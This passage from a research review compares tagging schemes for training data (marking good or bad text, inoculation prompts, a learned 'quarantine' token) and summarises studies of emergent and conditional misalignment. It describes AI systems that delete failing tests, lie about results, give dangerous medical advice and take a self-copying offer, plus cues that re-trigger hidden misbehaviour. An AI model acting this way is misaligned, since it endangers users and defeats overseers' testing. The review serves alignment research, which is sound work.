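All of this concerns what a model knows, not how it behaves as an agent, and the method only partly carries over to an AI system's own misconduct. Lee and colleagues could pair each tagged answer with a refusal, which is nearly the same for every dangerous question. If the tagged text shows an AI system hiding a failed test, somebody has to write or find an untagged counterpart that shows honest behaviour in the same situation.

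### Giving a new token a meaning

An inoculation prompt works because the model already understands its words, which isn't true of a new token. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give a new token meaning before fine-tuning. They added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model, then midtrained the model on synthetic documents about AI systems that may misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well everywhere else.

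In one of these documents, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm after lifting weights. The AI system, in quarantine mode, plays down the chance of a heart attack and suggests rest and ibuprofen. A researcher then explains in a note that outside the mode, the system would have told the user to seek emergency care at once.

The researchers mixed the documents, which totaled 300 million tokens, with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text. After teaching the model to hold a conversation, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 requests for medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, each paired with a dangerous answer. During fine-tuning, the system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, placed the model in quarantine mode. They then tested the model without the token.

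The rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 on new questions like those in the fine-tuning data (in distribution), compared with 0.49 for a matching model that had skipped the midtraining. On six broader tests (out of distribution), the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The broader tests included questions about the model's goals and an offer to let it copy itself elsewhere if it ran a malicious database command.

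The documents behind these figures covered risky advice, help for malicious users, and rogue behaviour such as deception. Documents about only one of these topics also reduced misalignment, even when that topic wasn't risky advice. This is encouraging because developers often can't predict exactly which flaws their fine-tuning data will contain. The models also kept harmless features of the data. When the dangerous advice was in German or in the style of Shakespeare, they kept using that language or style in other settings.

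Even so, ordinary inoculation prompting did better overall. O'Brien and colleagues used 64 rewordings of a sentence that asks for harmful advice. The resulting model gave less risky advice than any midtrained model and scored about the same on the broader tests. It also carried over two of the four styles, capital letters and verse, better than the midtrained models did.

Midtraining did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning experiment, where the reward depended only on how dangerous the advice was. Without protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. Midtraining on the full mix of documents kept it close to the minimum in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions, which is closer to real training on mixed data, inoculation prompting was better again.

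The results for the 120-billion-parameter model also did not carry over reliably to other sizes. Midtraining had no consistent benefit for the 30-billion model. For the 550-billion model, it substantially reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made little difference to risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings for the 120-billion model, so better settings might help the others, but a developer would have to search for them for each model.

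Adding more documents didn't reliably help either. The effect was slight with 10 million tokens of them and strongest with 300 million. With 1.8 billion, in-distribution misalignment rose to 0.38, compared with 0.26 at the best point in the same series. Each document shows an AI system misbehaving but limits that behaviour to quarantine mode. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learns the behaviour more readily than the limit, as other researchers have found with negated and conditional statements. If so, developers who explain a bad tag through examples may teach the misbehaviour itself.

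### Whether a bad tag needs a meaning first

Several of these experiments suggest that a tag for bad data needs a meaning before training on that data begins. Tan and colleagues found that an arbitrary string did not inoculate the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave their quarantine prompts to a model without the midtraining, and the prompts didn't reduce misalignment. Without the midtraining, the name of the mode was just a series of ordinary tokens, and although it contains the English word "quarantine", that vaguely suitable meaning was not enough.

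A developer can teach a model what an inoculation prompt means, but not dependably. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts while training on data with both habits. The Bob sentence kept the model from answering in Spanish by default about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish directly. The Alice sentence was much less effective. Training with it should have taught the model to answer in Spanish without capitals, but the average probability of such replies levelled off at roughly 0.7%.

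It's also unclear how precise the mark's meaning has to be. O'Brien and colleagues midtrained some models on documents in which quarantine mode had nothing to do with misbehaviour. In one set, the AI system in that mode related every question to baking. In another, the mode made no difference. After fine-tuning on dangerous advice, these models were still less misaligned than the baseline, by an average of 9 points in distribution and 13 out of distribution. Documents about unsafe behaviour gave reductions of about 32 and 20 points, so the irrelevant documents provided well over half of the benefit out of distribution. In reinforcement learning, however, they did not protect the model.

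Part of the effect may be conditionalization, in which a model ties what it learns to any fixed feature of the training context, relevant or not. Lee and colleagues cite Riché and Warncke (2026), who found that irrelevant patterns reproduce a substantial share of the published results on inoculation prompting.

When Lee and colleagues left the token out of continued pretraining and used it only in fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 79.2% to 36.9%, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Fine-tuning alone therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reduction. In both versions, adding the token made refusal words such as "Cannot" less likely in the model's internal predictions, but only in the full version did it also make words such as "virus" more likely. Fine-tuning was enough for the token to control refusals, but the model connected it to the hazardous subject only when the token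 had also appeared in the pretraining documents.

A much earlier example comes from machine translation, where developers often lack enough pairs of translated sentences. In back-translation, a model translates genuine target-language sentences into the source language to create extra pairs, but the source sentences it produces are often poor. Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a reserved token before each machine-made source sentence and left it off when translating real text. The token had no prior meaning, yet this worked as well as or better than the usual method of adding noise to the machine-made sentences. The method is only loosely comparable to marking misbehaviour, because the poor text was in the model's input and the output it learned to produce was genuine.

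Success seems to depend on whether the same training run also contains good text without the tag. Caswell and colleagues trained their model on real sentence pairs without the token and machine-made pairs with it, so it could learn what the token meant from the contrast. Lee and colleagues created a similar contrast by using the same questions with and without the token. In the experiments where an arbitrary tag failed, every example in the final fine-tuning set was bad and had the tag. The model could fit that data equally well by changing its behaviour everywhere or only when the tag was present, and only a meaning learned earlier for the tag would favour the narrower change.

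This would make a bad tag easier to introduce in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In the example of 1,000 texts about AI conduct, the 100 that show misbehaviour are tagged and the 900 acceptable ones aren't, so even an arbitrary token should acquire a meaning. A developer who fine-tunes on the 100 bad texts alone would do better to describe the misbehaviour in words. The untagged texts also have to cover the same situations as the tagged ones. If the tagged texts show an AI system deleting a failing test, some of the untagged texts should show a system reporting one. Otherwise the model could learn to associate the tag with failing tests, and would have no untagged example of how to handle them.

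## What the model does when no tag is present

How a model behaves without a tag depends on which texts its developers left untagged in training. Marking good data and marking bad data leave different texts untagged, so the two methods produce very different default behavior even with the same data.

### The default in the example

In the earlier example of 1,000 texts about AI conduct, perfect labels leave 800 texts untagged under mark-good, including all 100 that show misbehaviour. A model that imitates its data in proportion will therefore misbehave 12.5% of the time when it sees no tag. A model trained on the same texts without tags would misbehave 10% of the time. The rate is slightly higher under mark-good because tagging removes good examples from the untagged pool. Under mark-bad, the 900 untagged texts contain no misbehaviour, so the rate is 0%.

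If g is the share of texts that get the good tag and b is the share that misbehave, the default under mark-good is b / (1 − g). It gets worse as the developer tags more text as good:

| Scheme | Untagged texts | Misbehaving texts among them | Untagged default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-good, tag means "exemplary" | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Mark-good, tag means "acceptable" | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Mark-bad | 900 | 0 | 0% |
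| Two-sided, ordinary text untagged | 700 | 0 | 0% |

In the extreme case, shown in the second row, every acceptable text carries the tag. All the untagged text then shows misbehaviour, so the model learns that a missing tag means an AI system is about to misbehave. A strict good tag is therefore safer when no tag is present, because it leaves some acceptable text untagged.

### Why real models depart from these figures

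The percentages assume that the model misbehaves exactly as often as its untagged texts do. Real models depart from this for several reasons.

The model's behaviour depends on the rest of the input as well as the tag. Suppose 50 of the 800 untagged texts under mark-good involve a failing test, and the AI system deletes the test in 40 of them. The model will then misbehave about 80% of the time when a prompt involves a failing test, although the average over all prompts is 12.5%. The average can therefore look tolerable even when the model often misbehaves by default in situations where misbehaviour is tempting.

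Sampling temperature also matters. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a single token decided whether the system misbehaved, a 12.5% chance of misbehavior would fall to 2%, but the 80% chance in the failing-test case would rise to 94%.

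The model doesn't fully separate tagged text from untagged text, so what it learns under a tag can affect how it behaves without one. This can improve its untagged behaviour if the tag marks good data, but can introduce some of the tagged misbehaviour if the tag marks bad data.

Text influences the model more when it appears late in training or closely matches the situation at hand. Later fine-tuning, which usually involves no tags, also changes the model's default behavior. The figures in the table are therefore best read as a guide to the direction in which each scheme pushes the model.

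### When a model runs on its default

Under mark-bad, the deployed model always runs without a tag, whereas under mark-good it does so only when something has gone wrong or someone uses it in a way its developer didn't plan for.

A developer would probably put the good tag in the system prompt, where a software error or a customer who writes their own system prompt could remove it. The model would then go back to producing an unsorted mixture of ordinary text and misbehavior, and the input would contain no warning for the user.

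If the developer releases the base model, other people write its input. They can add the tag if they know about it, but many will use software written for models without tags. Users don't need to add a tag if the model was trained under mark-bad.

Fine-tuning can also leave out the tag. If a company adapts a mark-good model to customer service using ordinary conversations, and doesn't put the tag before every one, it starts from the 12.5% default and trains the model in a state the original developer never meant to use. Under mark-bad, untagged conversations match the deployment context, but the model learns any misbehaviour in them as part of its default behaviour.

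The model also reads and continues text from other sources, such as emails, web pages and the logs of other AI systems. This text normally has no tags, which creates a problem specific to mark-bad, because misbehaving text always came with the bad tag in training. A deployed model might read an untagged log in which another system deletes a failing test, a combination absent from its training data. It may treat the log as evidence that misbehaviour is normal in this context and continue in the same way. The predicted 0% default therefore applies only to inputs that resemble the untagged training texts, and a log full of misconduct doesn't. The developer could run the classifier on incoming text and tag whatever it catches, but only if the tag doesn't also affect the model's reply.

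### When almost every text has a tag

If developers tag almost all the training data, an untagged input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Korbak and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they measured general ability by checking how closely their models' predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model, on text that GPT-3 had written. For the prose tasks, they put one good tag at the start of each sample. Nearly every sentence in the training data had its own tag, so the later, untagged sentences of a sample differed from what the models had seen in training.

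Leaving a random 1% of the training sentences untagged brought the models slightly closer to GPT-3 and did almost no harm to alignment. The researchers conjecture that GPT-3's text is unlike the training data of a model trained with tags, and that a few untagged sentences reduce this problem.

The conjecture is about general ability, and the experiment gives little evidence of how the models behave without tags, since Korbak and colleagues always generated text after a good tag. A random 1% sample contains good and bad sentences in the same proportions as the whole corpus, which suggests that any default the model learns from it would be the unsorted mixture. Even that is uncertain, because an untagged sentence in training usually had tagged neighbours. If each sentence has a 1% chance of being untagged, a document of ten sentences will almost never be completely untagged.

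Gao and colleagues measured how well a model trained with web addresses performs without them. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them without web addresses on ten tasks, including science questions and common-sense reasoning. A standard model averaged 55.7%, while a model trained with a web address at the start of every document averaged 50.3%. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for the standard model.

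Leaving the addresses out of the last 10% of training raised the average to 56.7%, the same as for a standard model trained on 50% more data. Omitting them from 10% of documents throughout training worked nearly as well (56.4%). Extending the final phase without addresses to 20% of training made little difference (56.8%), while extending it to 30% lowered the score slightly (56.2%).

The model still responded to addresses after the final phase. When Gao and colleagues put an invented address that suited the task before each question, the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the same addresses barely affected the standard model. A Wikipedia address also reduced the toxicity of the generated text more than it did in the standard model. On one set of common-sense questions, asked without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan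 and 54.7% with no address. So a model can recover normal use without a tag and still respond to one, though on those questions its score without a tag was much closer to its score with the worse tag.

Most of these tests measure ability, and Gao and colleagues did not study what happens after fine-tuning. Their 50.3% result is also a poor guide to mark-good and mark-bad, which both leave most text untagged. It applies more directly to two-sided marking that covers the whole corpus.

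### What a final phase without tags would do

A developer who copied this recipe would have to decide which texts to use in the final phase. Web addresses describe where a text comes from, so removing them from a random sample does no obvious harm. Good and bad tags sort text by conduct, so a random sample without them would mix good and bad text without marking which is which.

Under mark-good, suppose the final phase uses a random sample of all 1,000 texts with the tags removed. One text in ten contains misbehaviour, so the phase moves the model's default rate of misbehaviour from 12.5% towards 10%. This small improvement comes from returning the exemplary texts to the untagged pool, and the default still reflects the unsorted mixture. The developer might be pleased that the model shows normal ability without the tag and overlook that it has also been trained on misbehaviour without the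 tag.

Under mark-bad, the same phase would raise the default rate of misbehavior from 0% towards 10%, because it would put misbehaving texts into the deployment context. It would do this at the end of training, when new data tends to have a large effect. Mark-bad doesn't need this phase to make the model usable, because 90% of its training texts already lack the tag. If the developer wants such a phase for another reason, every text in it has to pass the classifier.

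A mark-good developer could also remove the misbehaving texts and train on the remaining 900 without tags. That would push the default towards 0%, but it requires a classifier that catches misbehaviour, which mark-good is supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, the developer could train this way on only the 200 exemplary texts, which are already labelled and so need no new classifier. But this training would have to outweigh everything the model learned earlier from the 800 untagged texts, and the closer it came to doing so, the less the tag would be needed.

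### Good traits that stay with the tag

A tag on bad text can also suppress things the developer wanted the model to learn from that text, although the mark-bad default has looked like the safe one so far.

This is a side effect of conditionalization, a model's tendency to tie what it learns to any fixed feature of its training input. Lee and colleagues cite replications of seven inoculation experiments, which suggest that the model often ties the wanted traits to a fixed prompt along with the unwanted ones.

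In one of these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 answers that were meant to be both French and playful. They wanted to keep the French and suppress the playfulness. When every training example included the same request for a playful answer, the model became less playful without the request, but it also spoke less French. Training with an irrelevant prompt had a similar effect, and it suppressed both traits completely when the researchers tested the models with no prefix.

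Experiments on emergent misalignment gave a milder version of the same result. When a model was trained on data containing bad medical advice, a system prompt that cast it as a chess player partly reduced the broad misbehaviour, although the prompt had nothing to do with medicine or harm. With insecure code, misalignment was clearly lower when training used the model's standard system prompt and testing used "You are a helpful assistant" than when the two prompts matched.

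To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no fixed string could serve as a cue. In the French example, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. The unwanted trait also came back in most of the other experiments, and for insecure code the reduction in misalignment disappeared entirely. Part of the benefit there probably came from the model treating the fixed prompt as a cue, although the rewording may also have made the inoculation less effective.

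The pattern didn't hold in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, where irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more widely. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers couldn't say how much of inoculation's benefit is due to conditionalization. They think most of the effect is genuine when the method works well.

Under mark-bad, the model is deployed without the tag, so it can lose good behavior through conditionalization, which is learning to show a behavior only when the tag is present. Suppose a tagged text shows an AI system diagnosing a difficult bug with great skill and then lying about the test results. The developer wants the model to learn the skill without the lying, but a fixed tag comes before both, so the model may tie both to the tag. In pretraining, the model should lose little of the skill, since the 900 untagged texts also show skilled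 work. It loses more in fine-tuning when every example carries the prompt, because it then has no untagged example of the skill.

If a model fine-tuned under a prompt scores well on safety without the prompt, it may have learned to separate good conduct from bad, or it may have learned little that applies outside the prompt. In the second case, its default behavior is close to what it was before fine-tuning. That's fine if the earlier model behaved well, but the fine-tuning has added nothing to how the model behaves without the prompt. A developer can check by testing for the wanted traits without the prompt as well as the unwanted ones.

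Under mark-good, conditionalization makes the model's default behavior worse. The model may tie good conduct to the tag more tightly than the developer wants, so less of it carries over to untagged input.

### Improving the default directly

A developer can avoid tying good conduct to a tag by leaving the good data untagged. *Alignment Pretraining* added untagged documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data and measured how far this shifted the model's default behavior.

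The researchers wrote 4,174 test questions with the help of a language model, drawing on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers asked each question in eight formats to keep the wording and the order of the options from distorting the results.

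For 2,671 of the questions, the training data included generated news reports, research papers, plot summaries and other documents about AI systems in similar situations. On average, about 2,800 documents per question showed a system taking the aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative, and a similar number showed the misaligned action. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread beyond the situations in the training data.

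Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. In the main runs, the added documents made up about 1% of both stages. In other runs, the researchers added documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them from synthetic documents. They then turned every model into an assistant the same way, by fine-tuning it on 2.15 million conversations and then training it on pairs of better and worse answers.

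This table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The assistant figures are for models without a system prompt, and "new questions" are those with no matching documents:

| Documents added | Base model | Base model, new questions | Assistant | Assistant, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
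| Aligned, throughout training | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Aligned, in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Aligned, at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Misaligned, throughout training | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Misaligned, at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

Adding 1% more data lowered the rate from 44.7% to 9.2%, which could not happen if the base model imitated all its data in proportion. The added documents probably had so much influence because they closely matched the test questions, while the rest of the corpus contained little about an AI system choosing its successor's loyalties. In the 1,000-text example, lowering the mark-good default from 12.5% to 5% would take 1,200 more untagged texts of good conduct if the model imitated in strict proportion, but far fewer may be enough if they are well chosen.

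Documents added at the very end of training had a larger effect on the base model than ten times as many documents added throughout training. This setup resembles a final phase of good, untagged text, which suggests that such a phase could outweigh a large unsorted corpus, at least until fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning narrowed the differences between the assistants but did not remove them. The assistant trained on aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the assistant without them. Its rate was 9.2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the rise to fine-tuning data that covered misuse and toxic content but included little about deception or seeking power. The assistant trained on misaligned documents throughout did better than the one with no added documents. The researchers suggest that knowing bad conduct well may make it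 easier to train away, which would fit Li and colleagues' findings on toxicity. But adding misaligned documents at the end made the assistant worse, so training on such documents is not a dependable way to improve default behavior.

The results also show how the assistants behave without a system prompt. The assistant without added documents chose the misaligned action 33.5% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, and at almost the same rate with no system prompt. The assistant trained on aligned documents throughout did so 9.3% of the time with the instruction and 13.2% without it. Even without the prompt, it chose the misaligned action far less often than the other assistant did with it.

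Adding the aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, and adding them later lowered it to 47%. The alignment test was also narrow. The models chose between two written options and did not carry out tasks, and the held-out questions concerned the same broad kinds of risk as the added documents. The researchers trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning on the assistants.

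The improvement may depend on the model responding as an AI. The test questions for the base models began by telling the model that it was an AI, which in a sense is a natural tag that makes the model draw on training data about AI systems. General personality traits such as agreeableness barely changed. A model that is continuing a novel or imitating a forum user may therefore gain little from the added documents.

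One side experiment came closer to marking good data. The researchers midtrained a model on 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new token, then told the model that it was that character. It chose misaligned actions less often than the model with no added documents, but much more often than a model midtrained on the main set of aligned documents. The comparison is hard to interpret because the story model had trained on data with most text about AI removed, which lowers misalignment by itself, and because much of the stories' text was plot and scenery. The result gives no reason to prefer tying good conduct to a token over leaving it untagged, though it doesn't show that using the token works worse.

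The researchers report that the better default persisted after another round of harmless fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data still caused emergent misalignment despite the aligned documents. So good untagged text can improve the default without protecting it from later training on bad text, which is one reason to combine it with inoculation prompting.

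## Which mark makes the more dangerous switch

A good tag and a bad tag both act as switches, because the trained model misbehaves more often when the tag is present under mark-bad and when it is absent under mark-good. Which switch is more dangerous depends on how much more the model misbehaves when it is on and how easily the switch gets turned on.

### Four quantities

The danger of a switch depends on four things. The first is how often the model misbehaves when the switch is on. The second is the gap between that rate and the rate when the switch is off, which indicates how much a developer would miss by testing only with the switch off. The third is how easily the switch flips, by accident or on purpose. The fourth is how far the misbehaviour spreads beyond the kinds of example in the training data. A switch that triggers only insecure code is less dangerous than one that also triggers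 lies and harmful medical advice.

The example of 1,000 texts gives values for the two rates and the gap, assuming perfect labels and a model that imitates its data in proportion:

| Scheme | What turns the switch on | Rate when on | Rate when off | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-bad | Adding the bad tag | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Mark-good, tag means "exemplary" | Omitting the good tag | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5 points |
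| Mark-good, tag means "acceptable" | Omitting the good tag | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

On these figures, the strict good tag is by far the weakest switch. The loose good tag is the most dangerous of the three, because simply leaving it out triggers as much misbehaviour as the bad tag does.

The harm also depends on how often the switch is on. If the strict good tag is missing from one conversation in 100, the model misbehaves in 0.125% of all conversations, or one in 800. A bad tag does the same damage if it gets into one conversation in 800. The strict good tag therefore does more harm only if it is omitted more than eight times as often as the bad tag is inserted.

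Accidental loss of the good tag could easily be that common. A bug can drop the system prompt, and the good tag with it, from every conversation a customer runs, while the bad tag, a reserved token, almost never appears in an input by chance. The good tag is safer against deliberate misuse, since a person who wants misbehaviour gets it every time by adding the bad tag but only one time in eight by removing the good one. However, that one-in-eight average understates what a determined user could get, because the user can also choose the situation. In the earlier failing-test case, the model misbehaved about 80% of the time without the good tag.

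### The argument that a bad tag is worse

Without tags, misbehaviour is scattered across many contexts in the training data, and the model learns to produce it in similar contexts. Mark-bad puts the same short string before every example of it.

The model will rely on a tag that marks bad data, because the tag predicts misbehaviour better than anything else in the input. Training therefore raises the probability of misbehaviour after the tag whatever the topic, even in situations where the model would otherwise rarely misbehave. For example, a model might delete a failing test one time in ten without the tag and every time with it.

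The argument also depends on someone being able to insert the bad tag, or something the model treats as that tag, into the input. It also depends on mark-good having no equivalent switch. Someone who removes a strict good tag gets output from a mixture of mostly ordinary text, and training has not tied anything else they could add specifically to misbehaviour.

Each of these steps can fail. The first depends on how much text the bad tag covers.

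### How much the tag concentrates

After the 2023 experiment, readers worried that the tags would make bad behaviour easy to trigger, and asked Korbak and colleagues whether they had run their models under the bad tag. They replied that the models tended to generate toxic text under it, but they gave no rate and had not systematically compared the models' capabilities under the two tags. They added that they had set the threshold so strictly that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good tag. The other 95% got the bad tag, so text under it was often harmless.

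How much a bad tag concentrates misbehaviour depends on the share of text it covers. Suppose a share b of the texts contain misbehaviour, and the bad tag covers a share m that includes all of them. A model that imitates in proportion will then misbehave under the tag at a rate of b / m. With b at 10%, the rate is 100% if the tag covers only the misbehaving texts, 33% if it covers 30% of all texts, and 10.5% if it covers 95%. A tag as broad as the one in the 2023 experiment should therefore barely concentrate misbehaviour. The answer that the models tended to be toxic under it included no figure, so it doesn't show whether they misbehaved more than proportional imitation predicts.

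The same formula gives the 12.5% for the strict good tag, which leaves every text that isn't exemplary untagged. A developer who marks bad data could get the same rate by tagging all of those texts, the 700 acceptable ones along with the bad ones, but would then lose most of the good text from the deployment context.

### Restoring the prompt after inoculation

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of what a bad tag does when it is switched on. The title refers to misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains certain cues. The paper tests whether inoculation prompting and two other remedies for emergent misalignment remove the misbehaviour or only hide it behind such cues.

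In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, together with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. The trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for this format, and behaved normally when it didn't.

Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the training with a system prompt that presented the odd answers as role play. Of ten models, four never gave the name Hitler when tested without the prompt, and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. The inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the later tests. When they restored the training prompt, the others gave the name nearly 100% of the time.

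The 31% usually used for comparison comes from models tested with no system prompt. Under the same role-play prompt, the models trained without inoculation gave the name 0% of the time. So the prompt did not trigger the persona until training linked the two, as the argument about concentration predicts. The switch also needed the unusual format, since all these tests used it.

The broader misbehaviour was much weaker. Dubiński and colleagues asked the models eight open-ended questions, unrelated to Hitler, from the original work on emergent misalignment. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the prompt and 13% with it, compared with 11% for the uninoculated models without a prompt. The switch released the persona almost completely, but misbehaviour on other topics was about as common as it was without inoculation.

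A more specific prompt suppressed the persona better when absent and triggered it nearly as often when present. No model gave the name Hitler without the prompt, and 90% of answers did with it. The two prompts also differed in how closely another prompt had to match them to bring the persona back. With the first, some loosely related and even opposite prompts did so in some training runs but not in others.

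Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similarity in the model's internal activations predicts such effects better than similarity in wording. They also tested the effect of the training prompt itself, using five sets of harmful advice, including medical, legal and financial advice. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without a system prompt, and 48.1% with the training prompt restored. That prompt told the model to be malicious, so some of the increase may come from the model following the instruction.

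Insecure code had a smaller effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on it under the same malicious prompt, and up to 31% of their answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt in the test. Some harmless prompts also raised the rate, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

They also retested the finding that insecure code does little damage when the user in the training examples asks for it. GPT-4.1, trained on examples in which the user requested insecure code for teaching, still gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When the test questions had a similar classroom framing, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3%). An honest explanation in the training data can therefore also become a switch, at least in some models.

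### Whether the tag adds to the danger

A high rate of misbehaviour under the tag doesn't show that tagging made the model more dangerous, because the same bad data might have produced as much misbehaviour, or more, without a tag. The useful comparison is between two models trained on the same data, one with the tag and one without, and both tested with the tag.

Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison with a dataset of trivia questions paired with confident wrong answers. The training prompt told the model to answer trivia wrongly, as if playing a game, and everything else helpfully. For each of two models, they built five versions of the dataset, with answers ranging from ones the model would probably have given to ones it was unlikely to give.

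| Training data and model | What the test counted | Trained with the prompt | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler persona, GPT-4.1 | Answers giving the name Hitler | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Wrong trivia answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Misaligned answers | 0.2–8.7% | 17.9–24.9% |
| Wrong trivia answers, Qwen3-32B | Misaligned answers | 2.7–15.8% | 5.8–17.3% |

All the models in the table were tested under the training prompt. Inoculation made DeepSeek safer even with the switch on. It helped Qwen with the most familiar answers and made little difference with the least familiar. The Hitler test was the only one where inoculation created a danger that the prompt hadn't posed before.

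Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when the model already strongly associates the trained behaviour with misalignment, as it would with Hitler. The wording of the prompts could also explain the difference. The trivia prompt described the flaw exactly and limited where it applied, so a model could follow it and still behave well on other questions. The role-play prompt was vague, and the model picked up the missing detail from the training data. If so, a precise description of the flaw makes a safer bad tag than a vague one. A new token with no meaning would be the vaguest tag of all, because the model would learn its meaning only from the bad text that follows it.

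### Whose text the model trains on

The range in each row of the table reflects how unfamiliar the training answers were to the model. With DeepSeek, misalignment under the prompt rose from 0.2% on the most familiar answers to 8.7% on the fourth of the five sets, then fell to 7.4% on the last. Training on answers the model would give anyway is called on-policy, and training on answers from another source is called off-policy. On-policy answers are already likely under the prompt, so training on them changes the model less.

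The benefit varies by model. With a shorter version of the trivia prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In a matching test, Qwen3-32B's rates were almost the same (12.0% and 12.1%). They differed (2.3% and 11.5%) after a stricter filter on the answers made the borrowed ones less familiar. With insecure code for teaching, using GPT-4.1's own answers reduced the effect of the classroom framing from 8.0% to 0%. A second way of generating the code gave nearly the same result.

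Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek was trained on Qwen's wrong answers and the reasoning that preceded them, it gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the prompt, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning. The reasoning typically explains that the user wants a wrong answer, so it works as a longer inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also compare the 3.1% with 18.4% in an earlier run, but most of that drop occurred even without the reasoning, so something else about the data must explain most of it.

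They use both results to explain why inoculation looks better in practice than in their own tests. A team at Anthropic reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning on production tasks, where the model generates its own attempts and reasons before answering. But the team tested the model without the training prompt, so that figure applies only when the switch is off.

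These findings count against using a bad tag in pretraining. People wrote most pretraining text, including most of its misbehaviour, so it is off-policy and seldom includes reasoning that explains the bad act. If the trend from fine-tuning carries over, a tag on such text should make a stronger switch than an inoculation prompt on a model's own output. Tagged synthetic stories might make a weaker switch, since developers can have the model write them and include the reasoning.

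### Switches that nobody labelled

A developer can't avoid switches by leaving bad data unmarked. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result with no tag or special prompt. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under a code-like system prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and at most 2.1%.

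Raising the share of insecure code had little effect. At 90%, GPT-4o misbehaved 25.0% of the time under the code-like prompt, barely more than at 20%, and still less than 0.4% of the time without the prompt. This is probably because every coding example in the mix was bad and every conversation was good, so code predicted misbehaviour perfectly at any proportion, just as a bad tag would. The code-like prompt also triggered misbehaviour on questions that had nothing to do with code.

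The switch can be subtler than a format. In another test, the training data consisted of recipes, and only those for fish and seafood contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave some to questions that mentioned fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of the time on the three questions with reported rates. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to test for this.

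Training on good examples afterwards weakened the code switch but didn't remove it. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the code-like prompt, about ten times its rate without that prompt. The Anthropic team saw a similar result on a larger scale. Safety training on chats removed a model's misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks.

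Mark-good leaves all the bad text untagged, so any feature that sets that text apart can become a switch. This weakens the claim that mark-good has no equivalent of the bad tag. If the misbehaving AI systems in the 100 bad texts mostly face a failing test, a failing test becomes the switch when the good tag is missing. It might work even with the good tag present if none of the exemplary texts show how a system should handle a failing test. The developer can watch for a bad tag but may never learn about a switch that arose by itself.

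O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence that an explicit prompt can replace such accidental switches. They tested the models from the reinforcement learning experiment that also rewarded formatting, using a neutral system prompt and questions with and without formatting instructions. The instructions raised misalignment most in the unprotected model, appreciably in the models with a quarantine token, and hardly at all after inoculation prompting. They suggest that inoculation prompting had already led the model to associate misbehaviour with the prompt, so it associated misbehaviour less with the format.

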